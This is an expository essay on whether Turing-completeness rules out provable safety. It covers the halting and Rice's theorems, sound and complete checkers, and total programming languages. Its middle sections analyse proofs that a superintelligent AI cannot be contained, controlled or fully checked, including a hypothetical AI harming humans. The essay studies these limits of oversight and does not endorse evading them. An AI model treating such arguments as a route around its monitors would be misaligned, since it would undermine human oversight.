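# The trade-off between Turing-completeness and provable properties in software systems

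## What the claim says and which theorems lie behind it

A programming language is Turing-complete if it can express every computation that any computer can perform, given enough time and memory. Most practical languages are Turing-complete, and no algorithm can correctly determine how every program in such a language will behave. This fact has led to the broader claim that expressive power and provable good behaviour trade off against each other, so that a designer who wants guarantees must give up some generality.

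One version of the claim concerns ordinary software. *Programming languages shouldn't and needn't be Turing complete* (2020), a workshop talk, argued that "Turing completeness bears a heavy price" because it limits how far automatic tools can help programmers write safer code, and that application programmers could in principle solve all their problems without it. Another version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not confined to narrow tasks. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) wrote that "safety certifiability and genuine generality therefore cannot be jointly maximised". Both versions rely on the same two theorems, from 1936 and 1953. The theorems are undisputed, but it is much less clear what they imply about a particular piece of software or learning system.

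### Machines, languages and universal programs

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) models computation on a person working with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of states and a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol. It scans one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

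Despite its simplicity, a Turing machine can, as far as anyone knows, compute whatever a digital computer with unlimited storage can. Old Dominion University's course page *Turing Completeness* calls this "something of an article of faith" backed by a great deal of circumstantial evidence. The page also gives the usual definition, that a language is Turing-complete if programmers can use it to simulate any Turing machine.

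Because a rule table is finite, one can write it as a string of symbols on another machine's tape. Turing used this to design a single machine that reads the description of any other machine and computes whatever that machine would compute. The software counterpart is a universal program, which can run any other program supplied to it as input. The Python interpreter is an everyday example.

Turing-completeness is a property of a language, and you can infer almost nothing from it about any one program written in that language. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. This program is quite predictable, whatever its language. The behavior of a universal program, by contrast, depends on the program it receives as input.

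Some specifications (formal statements of what a system must or must not do) can be proved or refuted even for universal programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the running example of a system that must never open a certain safe. A universal program with a wire to the safe violates this specification, because its input can be a program that opens the safe. Without the wire, the universal program still simulates its input and computes everything computable, but it provably never opens the safe because it has no instruction that reaches it. With the wire in place, no algorithm can decide for every input whether it leads to an open safe.

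### The halting theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program, whether it finishes or runs forever. No program can solve it. Turing's 1936 paper contains a closely related result, that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol. Strachey (1965) published a short proof of the modern result in a letter to the editor titled "An impossible program".

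The proof starts by supposing that there is a program T that takes the text of any program, always halts, and outputs "yes" if that program would halt and "no" if it would not. One could then write a program P that runs T on P's own text, loops forever if the output is "yes", and stops if it is "no". Either way T is wrong about P, so T cannot exist. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, later guided a computer program through a formal proof of the theorem, stated for Lisp programs instead of Turing machines.

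A yes-or-no question is decidable if some always-halting algorithm answers it correctly in every instance. Halting is undecidable. Running a program long enough will reveal that it halts if it does, but if it doesn't, waiting never settles the question. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that a halting program has a finite witness, its own run, whereas the claim that a program never halts concerns infinitely many steps. "This program never opens the safe" has the same logical form as "this program never halts". One bad run refutes it, and no finite list of good runs establishes it, though a proof can.

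### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that nearly every question about what programs compute is undecidable, like the halting problem.

The exact statement needs two definitions. A program computes a partial function: it assigns an output to each input on which it halts, and nothing to the inputs on which it runs forever. A semantic property is one that depends only on this function, so that two programs computing the same function either both have the property or both lack it. The property is non-trivial if at least one partial computable function has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem, in the form now usual, is that every non-trivial semantic property of partial computable functions is undecidable. In symbols, let φₓ be the function that program number x computes, and let P be any set of partial computable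 functions other than the empty set and the set of all of them. Then no always-halting algorithm determines, for every x, whether φₓ belongs to P. (Rice's own version was about the sets of numbers that programs list.)

The proof turns any algorithm for P into an algorithm for halting. Take as the concrete property "never returns the number 7, whatever the input". It is non-trivial, since a program that always returns 7 lacks it and a program that runs forever on every input has it. Now take any program M and input w for which one would like to know whether M halts. Construct a program Q which, on any input n, does two things:

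1. It runs M on w and throws the result away.
2. It returns 7.

If M halts on w, then Q returns 7 on every input and lacks the property. If M runs forever on w, then Q never reaches the second step, so it returns nothing and has the property. An algorithm that could tell from Q's text whether Q ever returns 7 would therefore let us determine whether M halts on w by constructing Q, without running it. The halting theorem rules out such an algorithm.

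The same argument works for any non-trivial P, not just the example with the number 7. Choose a computable function g such that exactly one of g and the function that is defined nowhere belongs to P, and let the second step of Q compute g(n). Alfonseca and colleagues' proof about superintelligent machines uses this construction with harm to humans in place of the 7.

Rice closed the paper by showing that some questions are undecidable even for total programs, which halt with an answer on every input. For example, no algorithm can determine for every total program whether it outputs 7 on at least one of its infinitely many possible inputs. A language in which every program halts therefore settles the halting question by design but leaves many other questions undecidable.

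### What Rice's theorem leaves open

The theorem covers a lot of ground, but its hypotheses are definite, and each of them marks a limit.

Rice's theorem applies to what a program computes, not to its text. Inspecting the text is enough to decide whether it contains a loop or an instruction for opening a safe. This is useful in practice because a property of the text can guarantee how the program behaves. For example, a program with no instruction that reaches the safe will not open it.

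The theorem also does not cover behaviour within a fixed number of steps. To find out whether a program opens the safe in its first million steps, one can run it for a million steps. Such a step budget makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a long time. Pérez-Acle proves that any algorithm that is always right about the first T steps must itself take roughly T steps on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the algorithm on its own text and, if an answer arrives within the budget, does the opposite. The finite memory of real computers also makes everything about them decidable in principle, but this helps little in practice. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ configurations, so after 2ᵐ steps it has halted or begun to repeat itself, but for a single kilobyte of memory 2ᵐ has more than two thousand digits.

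The theorem also doesn't make any single program undecidable, because undecidability applies only to an infinite family of questions. For a single program the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" or "print no", gives it correctly. Finding out which one requires a proof. Rice acknowledged that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", but such a method may be hard to find. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it meets one that is not the sum of two primes. The program never opens the safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still an open problem in November 2026.

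Finally, Rice's theorem rules out only algorithms that are right about every program, so an algorithm that sometimes errs can still be useful if its errors are harmless.

### Sound, complete, always halting

A checker is an always-halting algorithm that accepts or rejects programs. It is sound if it never accepts a program that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects a program that has it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) concludes that no analysis of behaviour can be sound, complete and always halting over arbitrary programs, and applies this to AI agents with examples such as "this agent stays within its refund limit". Toy procedures for the property "this program halts" show that any two of the three are possible.

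One simple termination checker accepts a program only if its text contains no loops and no routine that can call itself. The checker always halts, and it is sound because a program without loops or recursion must reach its end. It is incomplete because it rejects some programs that halt, such as one that counts to ten in a loop and stops.

Another procedure accepts every program except the one-line program "repeat forever". It never rejects a program that halts, so it is complete, and it finishes immediately. But it is unsound, because it accepts every longer program that runs forever.

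Another option is to run the program and accept it when it halts. This procedure is sound and complete, but it runs forever on a program that never halts, so it is not a checker in the sense defined above.

For many requirements, this last option is less useful than it looks. Watching a program will catch every opening of the safe, but it cannot show that a program still running will never open it. Pérez-Acle shows that other rules are even harder to check this way. One requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and if one has fallen behind, an observer cannot tell whether it has ended or is just slow. Finite observation therefore cannot always confirm compliance, nor can it always reveal a violation. The same holds for the rule that every request must eventually get an answer.

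Engineers mostly choose soundness and accept that some valid programs will be rejected. The type systems in many programming languages, which screen out nonsensical operations before a program runs, are sound but incomplete. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites the tiny function that applies its argument to itself as an example of a rejected program. The same work notes that program analysis usually takes place in very specific contexts, where the general limits may not be a problem. It also reports a movement in favour of mostly sound analyses where full soundness is impractical.

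Kang and Kim consider a statistical model that proposes candidate proofs or attacks to a mechanical verifier. If the question is undecidable and the search has any computable cut-off, the combined system gives up on infinitely many problems that do have an answer, however good the model is, though a better model finds more of the answers in the time allowed.

### Four readings of the claim

The claim that Turing-completeness is incompatible with proof can mean at least four things, and writers often switch between them without saying so.

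- Reading 1: no checker is right about every program.
- Reading 2: no single Turing-complete system has a proof of safety.
- Reading 3: no system that learns without limit has a proof of safety.
- Reading 4: any sound checker must reject some good programs.

Reading 1 is Rice's theorem applied to whichever non-trivial semantic property one cares about. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) lists versions of this result for harm to humans, containment, control, monitoring and compliance with ethical rules, and adds one for whether an AI pursues its intended objective. But the paper also holds that one can enumerate a set of provably aligned AIs, which indicates how far Reading 1 is from Reading 2.

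Reading 4 is also a theorem. It follows from Reading 1, because a sound checker that never rejected a good program would be right about all programs. Pérez-Acle gives a more informative proof by constructing a safe program that the checker rejects. For any sound checker C, let q be the program that runs C on q's own text, opens the safe if C accepts, and otherwise does nothing. If C accepted q, then q would open the safe and C would be unsound. So C rejects q, which then does nothing and is therefore safe. The text of q is only a fixed amount longer than that of C. Adding rules to C may let it accept q, but the same construction then produces another safe program that the extended checker rejects.

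How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions on a small simulated machine, and sound methods settled the safety of 98.2 percent of them. Among 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, a test run of 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. Hard cases seem to be rare unless somebody builds them. But random instruction sequences are a poor model of working software, and an even poorer one of software written by an attacker. Crude checkers can also reject many safe programs even when there is no attacker. In a separate experiment on finite models, a checker that refused every model containing the forbidden operation accepted 71.9 percent of the safe three-state models and only 47.3 percent of the safe five-state ones.

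Reading 2 does not follow from either theorem, and taken literally it is false. The program that prints one line and stops is a counterexample, and so is the universal program with the cut wire, which can compute anything. But for every proof system that proves only truths and is strong enough to express claims about safety, there are safe programs that it cannot prove safe. To construct one, put the proof system in the place of the checker, and let q search through all its proofs and open the safe if it finds a proof that q is safe. Then q is safe, and the system contains no proof of it. Such programs are contrived, though, and a designer can avoid building them. Even Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can certify a specific, fixed finite system, though this is often impractical, and directs the main objection at systems that go on to rewrite themselves. Reading 2 still leaves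 the practical question of whether anyone can write a proof for a system large enough to be useful. Engineers have tried to do so for operating-system kernels, compilers and blockchain contracts.

Reading 3 has a more serious argument behind it. A system that can learn anything computable might end up behaving like any program, so predicting its behavior looks as hard as predicting that of an arbitrary program. The argument's weak step is assuming that a safety proof must predict behavior. The proof about the cut wire holds for every program that could be inside, without predicting what any of them will do. Whether the same approach works for a learner depends largely on the specification. A designer can enforce "never opens the safe" from outside by restricting a channel, but "always gives good advice" concerns the content of what the learner has come to compute, so restricting a channel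 can't guarantee it.

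## Two proofs that a general AI cannot be fully checked or trusted

Two papers apply the theorems of 1936 and 1953 to advanced AI. The first is about a checker meant to determine from outside whether a superintelligent machine will do harm. The second is about an AI that answers questions and that people assume is never wrong. Both proofs are short and essentially sound, but it is less clear what they imply about a machine that somebody might actually build.

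### The harming problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that outdoes the best human brains in practically every field. In the paper's formal model, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. Containing the machine means stopping it from acting when R(D) would harm humans and letting it act otherwise.

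They divide this task between two procedures. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. Control(R, D) calls Harm and disables the run if the answer is "true" or allows it if "false". Control is trivial to write given Harm, so the question is whether Harm can exist.

To show that no procedure Harm can decide whether a program will harm humans, Alfonseca and colleagues reuse the construction behind Rice's theorem. Their program HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T on an input I, then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in finite time. They argue that running T harms nobody because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem.

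The definition of containment is very demanding because Control must allow a run if and only if the run is harmless. A strategy that blocks every harmful run and a few harmless ones does not count, even though it would keep everybody safe. Harm therefore has to be sound and complete, and it must always halt. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in the best case we must live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging machines. That is true only if blocking a harmless machine counts as an error, since a sound checker makes no other kind.

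The proof also requires T to be harmless whatever it computes, and its only justification for this is that T has no connection to the world. This is a safety argument that covers arbitrary programs, the same one that applies to the universal program with the cut wire. It undercuts the claim in the paper's abstract that strict containment requires simulating the contained program, because we can know that T does no harm without simulating it.

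### From all programs to one machine

So far the result is about arbitrary programs. To extend it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine could run, and that the language of R contains the operation HarmHumans(). They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The assumption leaves open whether a program encoded in D can trigger HarmHumans() when R simulates it, and this determines whether we can conclude anything about a particular R. If it can, R is like the universal program with its wire in place. No algorithm can tell for every D whether R(D) does harm, but R is provably unsafe, so it isn't an example of a safe machine whose safety nobody can prove.

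If R simulates programs without giving them access to HarmHumans(), and never calls it itself, then R provably never harms anyone. Yet R still satisfies the assumption as written, because the operation exists in its language.

Another problem is that treating harm as an explicit operation makes the reduction easy but would make containment easy too, because engineers could delete the operation from the language or have an output filter refuse to execute it. Real harm seldom takes this form. The same paragraph of chemistry may help one reader and enable another to poison somebody, and no instruction in the program marks the difference. The difficulty of specifying harm is a serious obstacle to proving an AI safe, but it would remain even if the AI were written in a language where every program halts.

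Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the programs instead. They write that formal verification is available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and has been used in applications such as train scheduling. They argue that such restrictions "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence", because superintelligent machines are written in Turing-complete languages, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as input. These features seem unavoidable to them if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

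The point about languages is weak, because people can write very predictable programs in a Turing-complete language, and engineers have proved correct an entire operating-system kernel written in one. The point about sensors and open-ended input is better, because a proof has to cover every input or state which inputs it assumes, and nobody has a complete formal description of the world. But this too is a problem about specifications and models of the environment.

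The paper also uses busy beavers to illustrate how hard the containment problem would be in practice. A busy beaver is a Turing machine with n states that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves at least as many symbols on the tape as any other halting n-state machine. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had identified the busy beavers only for n below 5. The best five-state machine known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 others that no one had been able to prove run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine, with vastly more states, would be even harder to assess.

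No algorithm can find the busy beaver for every n, but individual cases can still be solved. In 2024 an online collaboration used a computer-checked proof to show that the existing record holder was the five-state champion. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The five-state machines that were hardest to analyze came from a search through all possible rule tables, and nobody designed them to be understood. A program of many thousands of lines can be easier to reason about if its programmers wrote it with a proof in mind.

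### Designed programs and found programs

CSER published its reply in February 2021, after press coverage had presented the paper as showing that safe AI is impossible. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The forum essay *design implement and verify* objects that the argument from Rice's theorem proves too much, because it applies equally to the property "adds 2 numbers". People can build calculators even though no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program adds.

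Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, was making this objection in the 2000s, before the paper was written, with computer chips as the example. No method can determine whether an arbitrary chip design multiplies correctly, but chip designers choose designs they can understand, so they can prove that a chip works.

The assumption that R can simulate anything is meant to block this reply, as CSER recognises. It answers that an AI could be engineered not to execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would run routines that are likely to finish and to help. CSER points out that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we don't call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

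This concedes more than necessary. Writing and running new programs is a large part of what makes an AI useful, so a ban on arbitrary subroutines would make it much less useful. The cut wire suggests a less severe restriction, which is to let the system run any program but limit what those programs can reach. The comparison with people shows that being able to run any program does not make an agent erratic, but it does not establish safety, since nobody has a safety proof for a person either. CSER itself warns that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

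Yampolskiy (2022) accepts that safety researchers who make this reply are right in theory, though his paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues at length that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He also notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". But he objects that the first general AI will probably not be built by people who design for safety. A leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there draws perhaps 100, or 1 percent. If each safety researcher is ten times as productive as the others, the chance that the first general AI is built with safety in mind rises to about 9 percent. In the other 91 percent of cases, Yampolskiy writes, we would have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

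Conference attendance is weak evidence about who will build what, and the last step of the argument confuses two meanings of "arbitrary". In Rice's theorem, it means that a checker must work on every possible program, including ones designed to defeat it. An AI built by a company with little interest in safety is still one particular program, and the theorem does not rule out a proof of its safety.

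A better argument is based on how AI systems are built. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who puts the chances of controlling a superintelligence that arrives as a black box at roughly zero, and who counts simulated evolution among the methods that guarantee we will not understand the result. Today's neural networks also come out of an optimisation process and are not written line by line, so they resemble the five-state machines that a search found more than they resemble a chip. The chip designers' reply therefore depends on a choice of method that most AI developers have not made. But this is a fact about engineering practice, and it would hold even if Rice's theorem were false.

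### Whether anything less than certainty is enough

Yampolskiy's second argument is about how much assurance is required. He expects that the best we can achieve is "safer AI, but ultimately not 100% safe AI". That would be enough for most products, but he holds that "there is no such thing as partial safety" for a technology that could end humanity.

Yampolskiy argues against full certainty on the grounds that proofs and the programs that check them can contain mistakes, that a physical computer may depart from the mathematical model a proof describes, and that our understanding of physics could change. These doubts are valid, but they apply to every program, including one that plays noughts and crosses, which he describes as fully controllable and safe because one can verify its source code. They show that no proof about a physical system gives absolute certainty, but if they don't count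 against the small program, they can't by themselves show that generality is what makes proof impossible.

Yampolskiy also offers a direct proof that control is impossible. If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", then obeying means disobeying, and disobeying also means failing to follow an order, so the AI is not under complete control either way. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of about forty impossibility results and conjectures from logic, economics, physics and other fields, marks this proof as holding "under degenerate conditions" and notes that it works equally well against control over a human being or oneself. Because the paradox applies to every agent that can take orders, it is little help in deciding how general an AI can safely be.

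In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy classify containment and verification as limits of deduction and trace both to Rice's theorem. They conclude that nobody can ever prove a 100 percent guarantee of safety, because deductive systems are limited and because we do not know the axioms of the physical world. Only the second reason supports a conclusion that broad, since many individual programs can still be completely proved correct relative to a model of the machine. They add that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and ask how much would be enough. That is a question of risk management, and different answers to it explain much of the disagreement between Yampolskiy and CSER. If one accepts a one-in-a-billion chance of failure from an aircraft but none from a superintelligence, no proof about a real machine will ever suffice, whatever language the machine is programmed in.

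The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues therefore establishes Reading 1 for the property of harming humans, and Reading 4 along with it. The paper does not support Reading 2, because its only result about a fixed machine concerns one that is plainly dangerous. It does not prove Reading 3 either. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that machine learning makes behaviour harder to anticipate, but their proof does not involve learning.

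### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The second proof turns the checker itself into the AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that receives an instance of some task and either answers it or abstains, for example by printing "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. On every instance it answers correctly or abstains. If the system uses randomness, any answer that it might give with non-zero probability must be correct.
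- A group of people *trusts* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on testing or on both, and it may be mistaken.
- The system is *human-level* if it has at least some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system has all three properties. Accuracy is close to soundness, but it covers negative verdicts as well as positive ones. The human-level requirement is a weaker form of completeness, because the system only has to match what people can prove.

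The main example is judging whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. For a system A that always halts and uses no randomness, Panigrahy and Sharan construct what they call the Gödel program, which works like the program q in Pérez-Acle's proof. The Gödel program runs A on itself, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise returns 0 and stops. If A is accurate, it must therefore output something else, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude that the program is well-behaved, but A cannot output that answer without being wrong.

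### The full construction

A real system might run forever on some questions, or answer differently from one run to the next. The simple program then fails, because its call to A might never return. The full version gets round this by taking a record of A's work as input instead of running A. Call the program G. Its input is a pair (P, T), where P is a program and T is supposed to be a trace, a step-by-step record of A examining P. G proceeds as follows:

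1. It checks whether T is a valid trace of A running on P. If not, it stops.
2. If T is valid and ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved, G runs P on the pair (P, T), puts the word "Not" in front of the output, and returns the result.
3. If T ends in any other way, G returns 0.

The first lemma is that if A is accurate, G halts on every input. Checking a trace takes finitely many steps, so G could run forever only in step 2, when it runs another program. G runs that program only if A has classified it as well-behaved. Since A is accurate, the program halts on every input, and so G halts too.

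According to the second lemma, A can never declare G well-behaved. Suppose it could, and let T* be a trace in which it does. The trace is valid and ends in "well-behaved", so when G is run on the pair (G, T*), it runs G on that same pair and returns the output with "Not" in front. The output would then have to equal itself with an extra word attached, which is impossible.

Panigrahy and Sharan state the second lemma for any A, but their argument works only if A is accurate. An inaccurate A could declare G well-behaved, and G would then call itself endlessly on the same input without producing any output, so no contradiction would arise. The theorem assumes that A is accurate, so the first lemma guarantees that G halts, and the contradiction follows.

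In the last step of the proof, people who trust A, meaning they assume it is accurate, can use the first lemma as a short proof that G is well-behaved. A has zero probability of giving that verdict, so by the definition A is not human-level.

### Planning, graphs and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan, who published the work at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, extend the result to other tasks. In planning, the system must find a sequence of moves from a start state to a goal state or show that none exists. Any run of a program becomes a planning problem if each configuration of the program is a state, each step is a move, and halting is the goal. An accurate and trusted system must therefore answer "don't know" on some planning problem that has no solution, even though there is a short proof that it has none.

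The result for graphs concerns finite problems, where undecidability plays no role. The system is asked whether a path leads from one point of a network to another, given a program that lists each point's neighbours. For every size T there is a network of that size with no such path, and an accurate system that runs for less than about T steps must abstain on it. People who trust the system have a proof of fixed length that no path exists. The system could find the answer by exploring the whole network, so the theorem bounds the number of steps needed to answer. Pérez-Acle's result on step budgets has the same structure.

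Asking for good probabilities instead of certainty does not avoid the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the true probability of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". They then build a randomised program that asks the system many times whether the program will halt, and estimates whether the system answers "halts" more than half the time. If the system does, the program almost always loops forever. If the system answers "halts" less than half the time, the program halts with probability at least 0.99. When p is exactly one half, the estimate rarely settles, so the program seldom halts. Every p above zero is therefore off by more than 0.25, so a calibrated system can never answer "halts" about this program, even though the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

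The result also extends to every non-trivial semantic property, under the same conditions as Rice's theorem, if A always halts and running A does not by itself give a program the property. One such property is never entering a state defined as harmful. An accurate and trusted safety checker must therefore fail to certify some program that its users can prove harmless.

### What the human adds

In each of these constructions, the problem that defeats the system contains a description of the system's own code. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, somewhat speculatively, that such questions may not be far-fetched for general-purpose systems. An AI that reviews software may well be given a program that calls the same AI. But for the theorem to apply, the program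 must also do the opposite of whatever the AI predicts, and few people have an honest reason to write such a program. Retraining the system to recognise that program does not help in general, because the retrained system has its own Gödel program.

Humans have less of an advantage over A than it first appears. Without further assumptions, they can prove only that if A is accurate, then G halts. To conclude that G halts, they also need the premise that A is accurate, which comes from the definition of trust. Another computer program that took the same premise as an axiom could draw the same conclusion. The theorem thus separates A from any reasoner, human or machine, that can safely assume A's accuracy. A cannot act on that assumption, because declaring G well-behaved would make A inaccurate.

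The definitions also have the strange consequence that whether a system qualifies as human-level can depend on whether anyone trusts it. If nobody trusts an accurate system, nobody can use the first lemma to prove that G halts, so the system may still qualify. It no longer qualifies once a single person trusts it, even though the system itself hasn't changed. If that person trusts the system only because it has passed many tests, their "proof" that G halts is no more reliable than the tests.

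The theorem has most force when trust rests on a proof. If engineers have proved that their checker never errs, the first lemma turns their proof into a proof that G halts, a fact the checker can never certify. This adds to Reading 4. A sound checker must reject some good programs, and people who have proved it sound can also prove that one of those programs is good. The theorem doesn't support Reading 2, because it allows that a powerful system might come with a proof of its own accuracy and only describes what such a system would have to leave unanswered.

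The argument resembles one made by the philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989. They argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human minds surpass all machines, because people can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. A central objection is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan say they claim only that an accurate and trusted AI must miss some problems that people can solve, not that humans surpass every AI. Their theorem explicitly assumes that the machine is accurate and trusted, while Lucas and Penrose relied on a certainty about soundness that critics said people lack. This assumption makes the theorem defensible but much narrower.

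The paper's wording has also become narrower. The first version of the preprint, from 2025, referred to "safe" systems and "artificial general intelligence", while later versions refer to accuracy and human-level reasoning. An accurate system in this sense makes no false claims, but it could still do great damage with true ones, and a system that sometimes gets a sum wrong is inaccurate but need not be dangerous. The human-level requirement is also stricter than the ordinary idea of general intelligence, because a system can fail it on a single contrived program. The theorem does not rule out human-level reasoning in a system that is occasionally wrong and that people rely on with that in mind.

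## Languages in which every program halts

A checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursion guarantees that they halt, but it severely limits what programmers can write. Total languages allow many kinds of repetition that are certain to end, and their compilers reject any other kind. A Turing-complete language can express programs that run forever, so no total language is Turing-complete.

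Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed a total language, one in which every program halts, for teaching and possibly for production work. He returned to the idea in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). In functional programming, a program consists of equations that define functions, and Turner objected that unlimited recursion breaks the ordinary rules for reasoning about equations. In Haskell, for example, one can define loop(n) = 1 + loop(n), and the compiler will treat loop(0) as an integer. Seo (2015) points out in *Total functional programming* that subtracting loop(0) from both sides of loop(0) = 1 + loop(0) then gives 0 = 1. The subtraction is invalid because loop(0) never produces an integer. A programmer therefore can't rely even on e − e = 0 without first making sure that e halts, whereas in a total language the rule always holds.

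### Recursion on smaller parts

Turner's main restriction is that a function may call itself only on a part of its input. The following function adds up the numbers in a tree, where a tree is either empty or a node with a number and two smaller trees:

```
sum Empty               = 0
sum (Node n left right) = n + sum left + sum right
```

The compiler accepts this function because both recursive calls are on subtrees, and a finite tree has finitely many levels, so the calls must run out. The compiler can check this without any information about the function's purpose, because the left-hand side of the equation defines "left" and "right" as parts of the input.

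Now take a fast way of raising x to the power n, where n/2 rounds down:

```
power x 0 = 1
power x n = power (x*x) (n/2)        if n is even
power x n = x * power (x*x) (n/2)    if n is odd
```

This function halves n at each call, rounding down, so to compute the 13th power it calls itself with 6, 3, 1 and 0. It halts for every n, but the compiler rejects it because a function can recurse only on part of its argument. Turner's language builds whole numbers by repeatedly adding one, so n − 1 counts as part of n, but n/2 does not, even though it is smaller than n. The programmer can get round this by passing the binary digits of n as a list, starting from the last digit. For 13 the list is 1, 0, 1, 1. Each call handles one digit and passes on the rest, and the function does the same multiplications as before.

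The rule is therefore a sound but incomplete checker for halting, as it must be (Reading 4). Turner estimated that about 80 percent of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey it, and conjectured that the others can be rewritten without becoming slower. The estimate came from working through examples, and Turner admitted that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor was difficult to express naturally. A crude method also works whenever one can compute an upper bound on an algorithm's running time. The programmer gives the function a step budget, an extra argument that starts at the bound and goes down by one with each call.

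Two further rules prevent the remaining ways a program could fail to return a result. Basic operations must always return something, so Turner sets 0/0 to 0. And a type may not contain functions that take that same type as input. Without the second rule, a function could run forever even if its definition never refers to itself. Let f be a function that takes a package, removes the function inside and applies it to the whole package. If s is a package containing f, then f(s) removes f and applies it to s, which is f(s) again.

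These rules still leave a powerful language. They amount to primitive recursion, in which the number of repetitions is fixed before the repetition starts, extended to functions that can take other functions as inputs. The logician Kurt Gödel studied this combination under the name System T. It can express every function on whole numbers that one can prove total from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

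### Programs that should never stop

A total language can accommodate programs that should run indefinitely, such as operating systems and web servers. Turner does this with separate types for data, which are always finite, and codata, which may be infinite. For example, an endless list of ones is codata, defined as a 1 followed by the list itself.

The rule for producing codata mirrors the rule for consuming data. A function that produces codata may call itself on any argument, but it must first produce a piece of output. A programmer can then write a server as a function from an endless stream of requests to an endless stream of responses. The server never finishes, but it computes each response in a finite number of steps. Provided that requests keep arriving and the hardware keeps working, the compiler guarantees that the server will always answer eventually, which no amount of observation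 could confirm.

This rule has false alarms too. Turner's example is the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing the primes. The usual program discards numbers until it meets the next prime, but the compiler can't verify that there will be another one, so the programmer has to build in a bound on the gap between consecutive primes.

### Why proof assistants insist on totality

In a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs, a function that runs forever can be a proof of something false. Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are both proof assistants and programming languages. They rely on a correspondence between programs and proofs, which Turner (2006) describes in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a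 proof of B. A false statement is a type with no values.

Suppose a language in which types are statements and programs are proofs allowed unlimited recursion. One could then declare a value "bad" whose type is a false statement and define it by the equation bad = bad. An ordinary type checker would accept this definition because both sides have the same type. The language would then contain a proof of a falsehood, from which anything can be derived. Harper (2014), in *decidability vs completeness*, makes the related point that type theories with unrestricted recursive types can be read as logics, but only as inconsistent ones.

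Rocq and Agda therefore check by default that recursive calls are on structurally smaller inputs, much as in Turner's rule. McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* gives an example that Agda rejects. The function fusc returns 0 for the input 0 and 1 + fusc(fusc(n)) for the input n + 1, so it always returns its input unchanged. But the outer recursive call is on fusc(n), and to see that this is smaller than n + 1, you must already know what fusc does.

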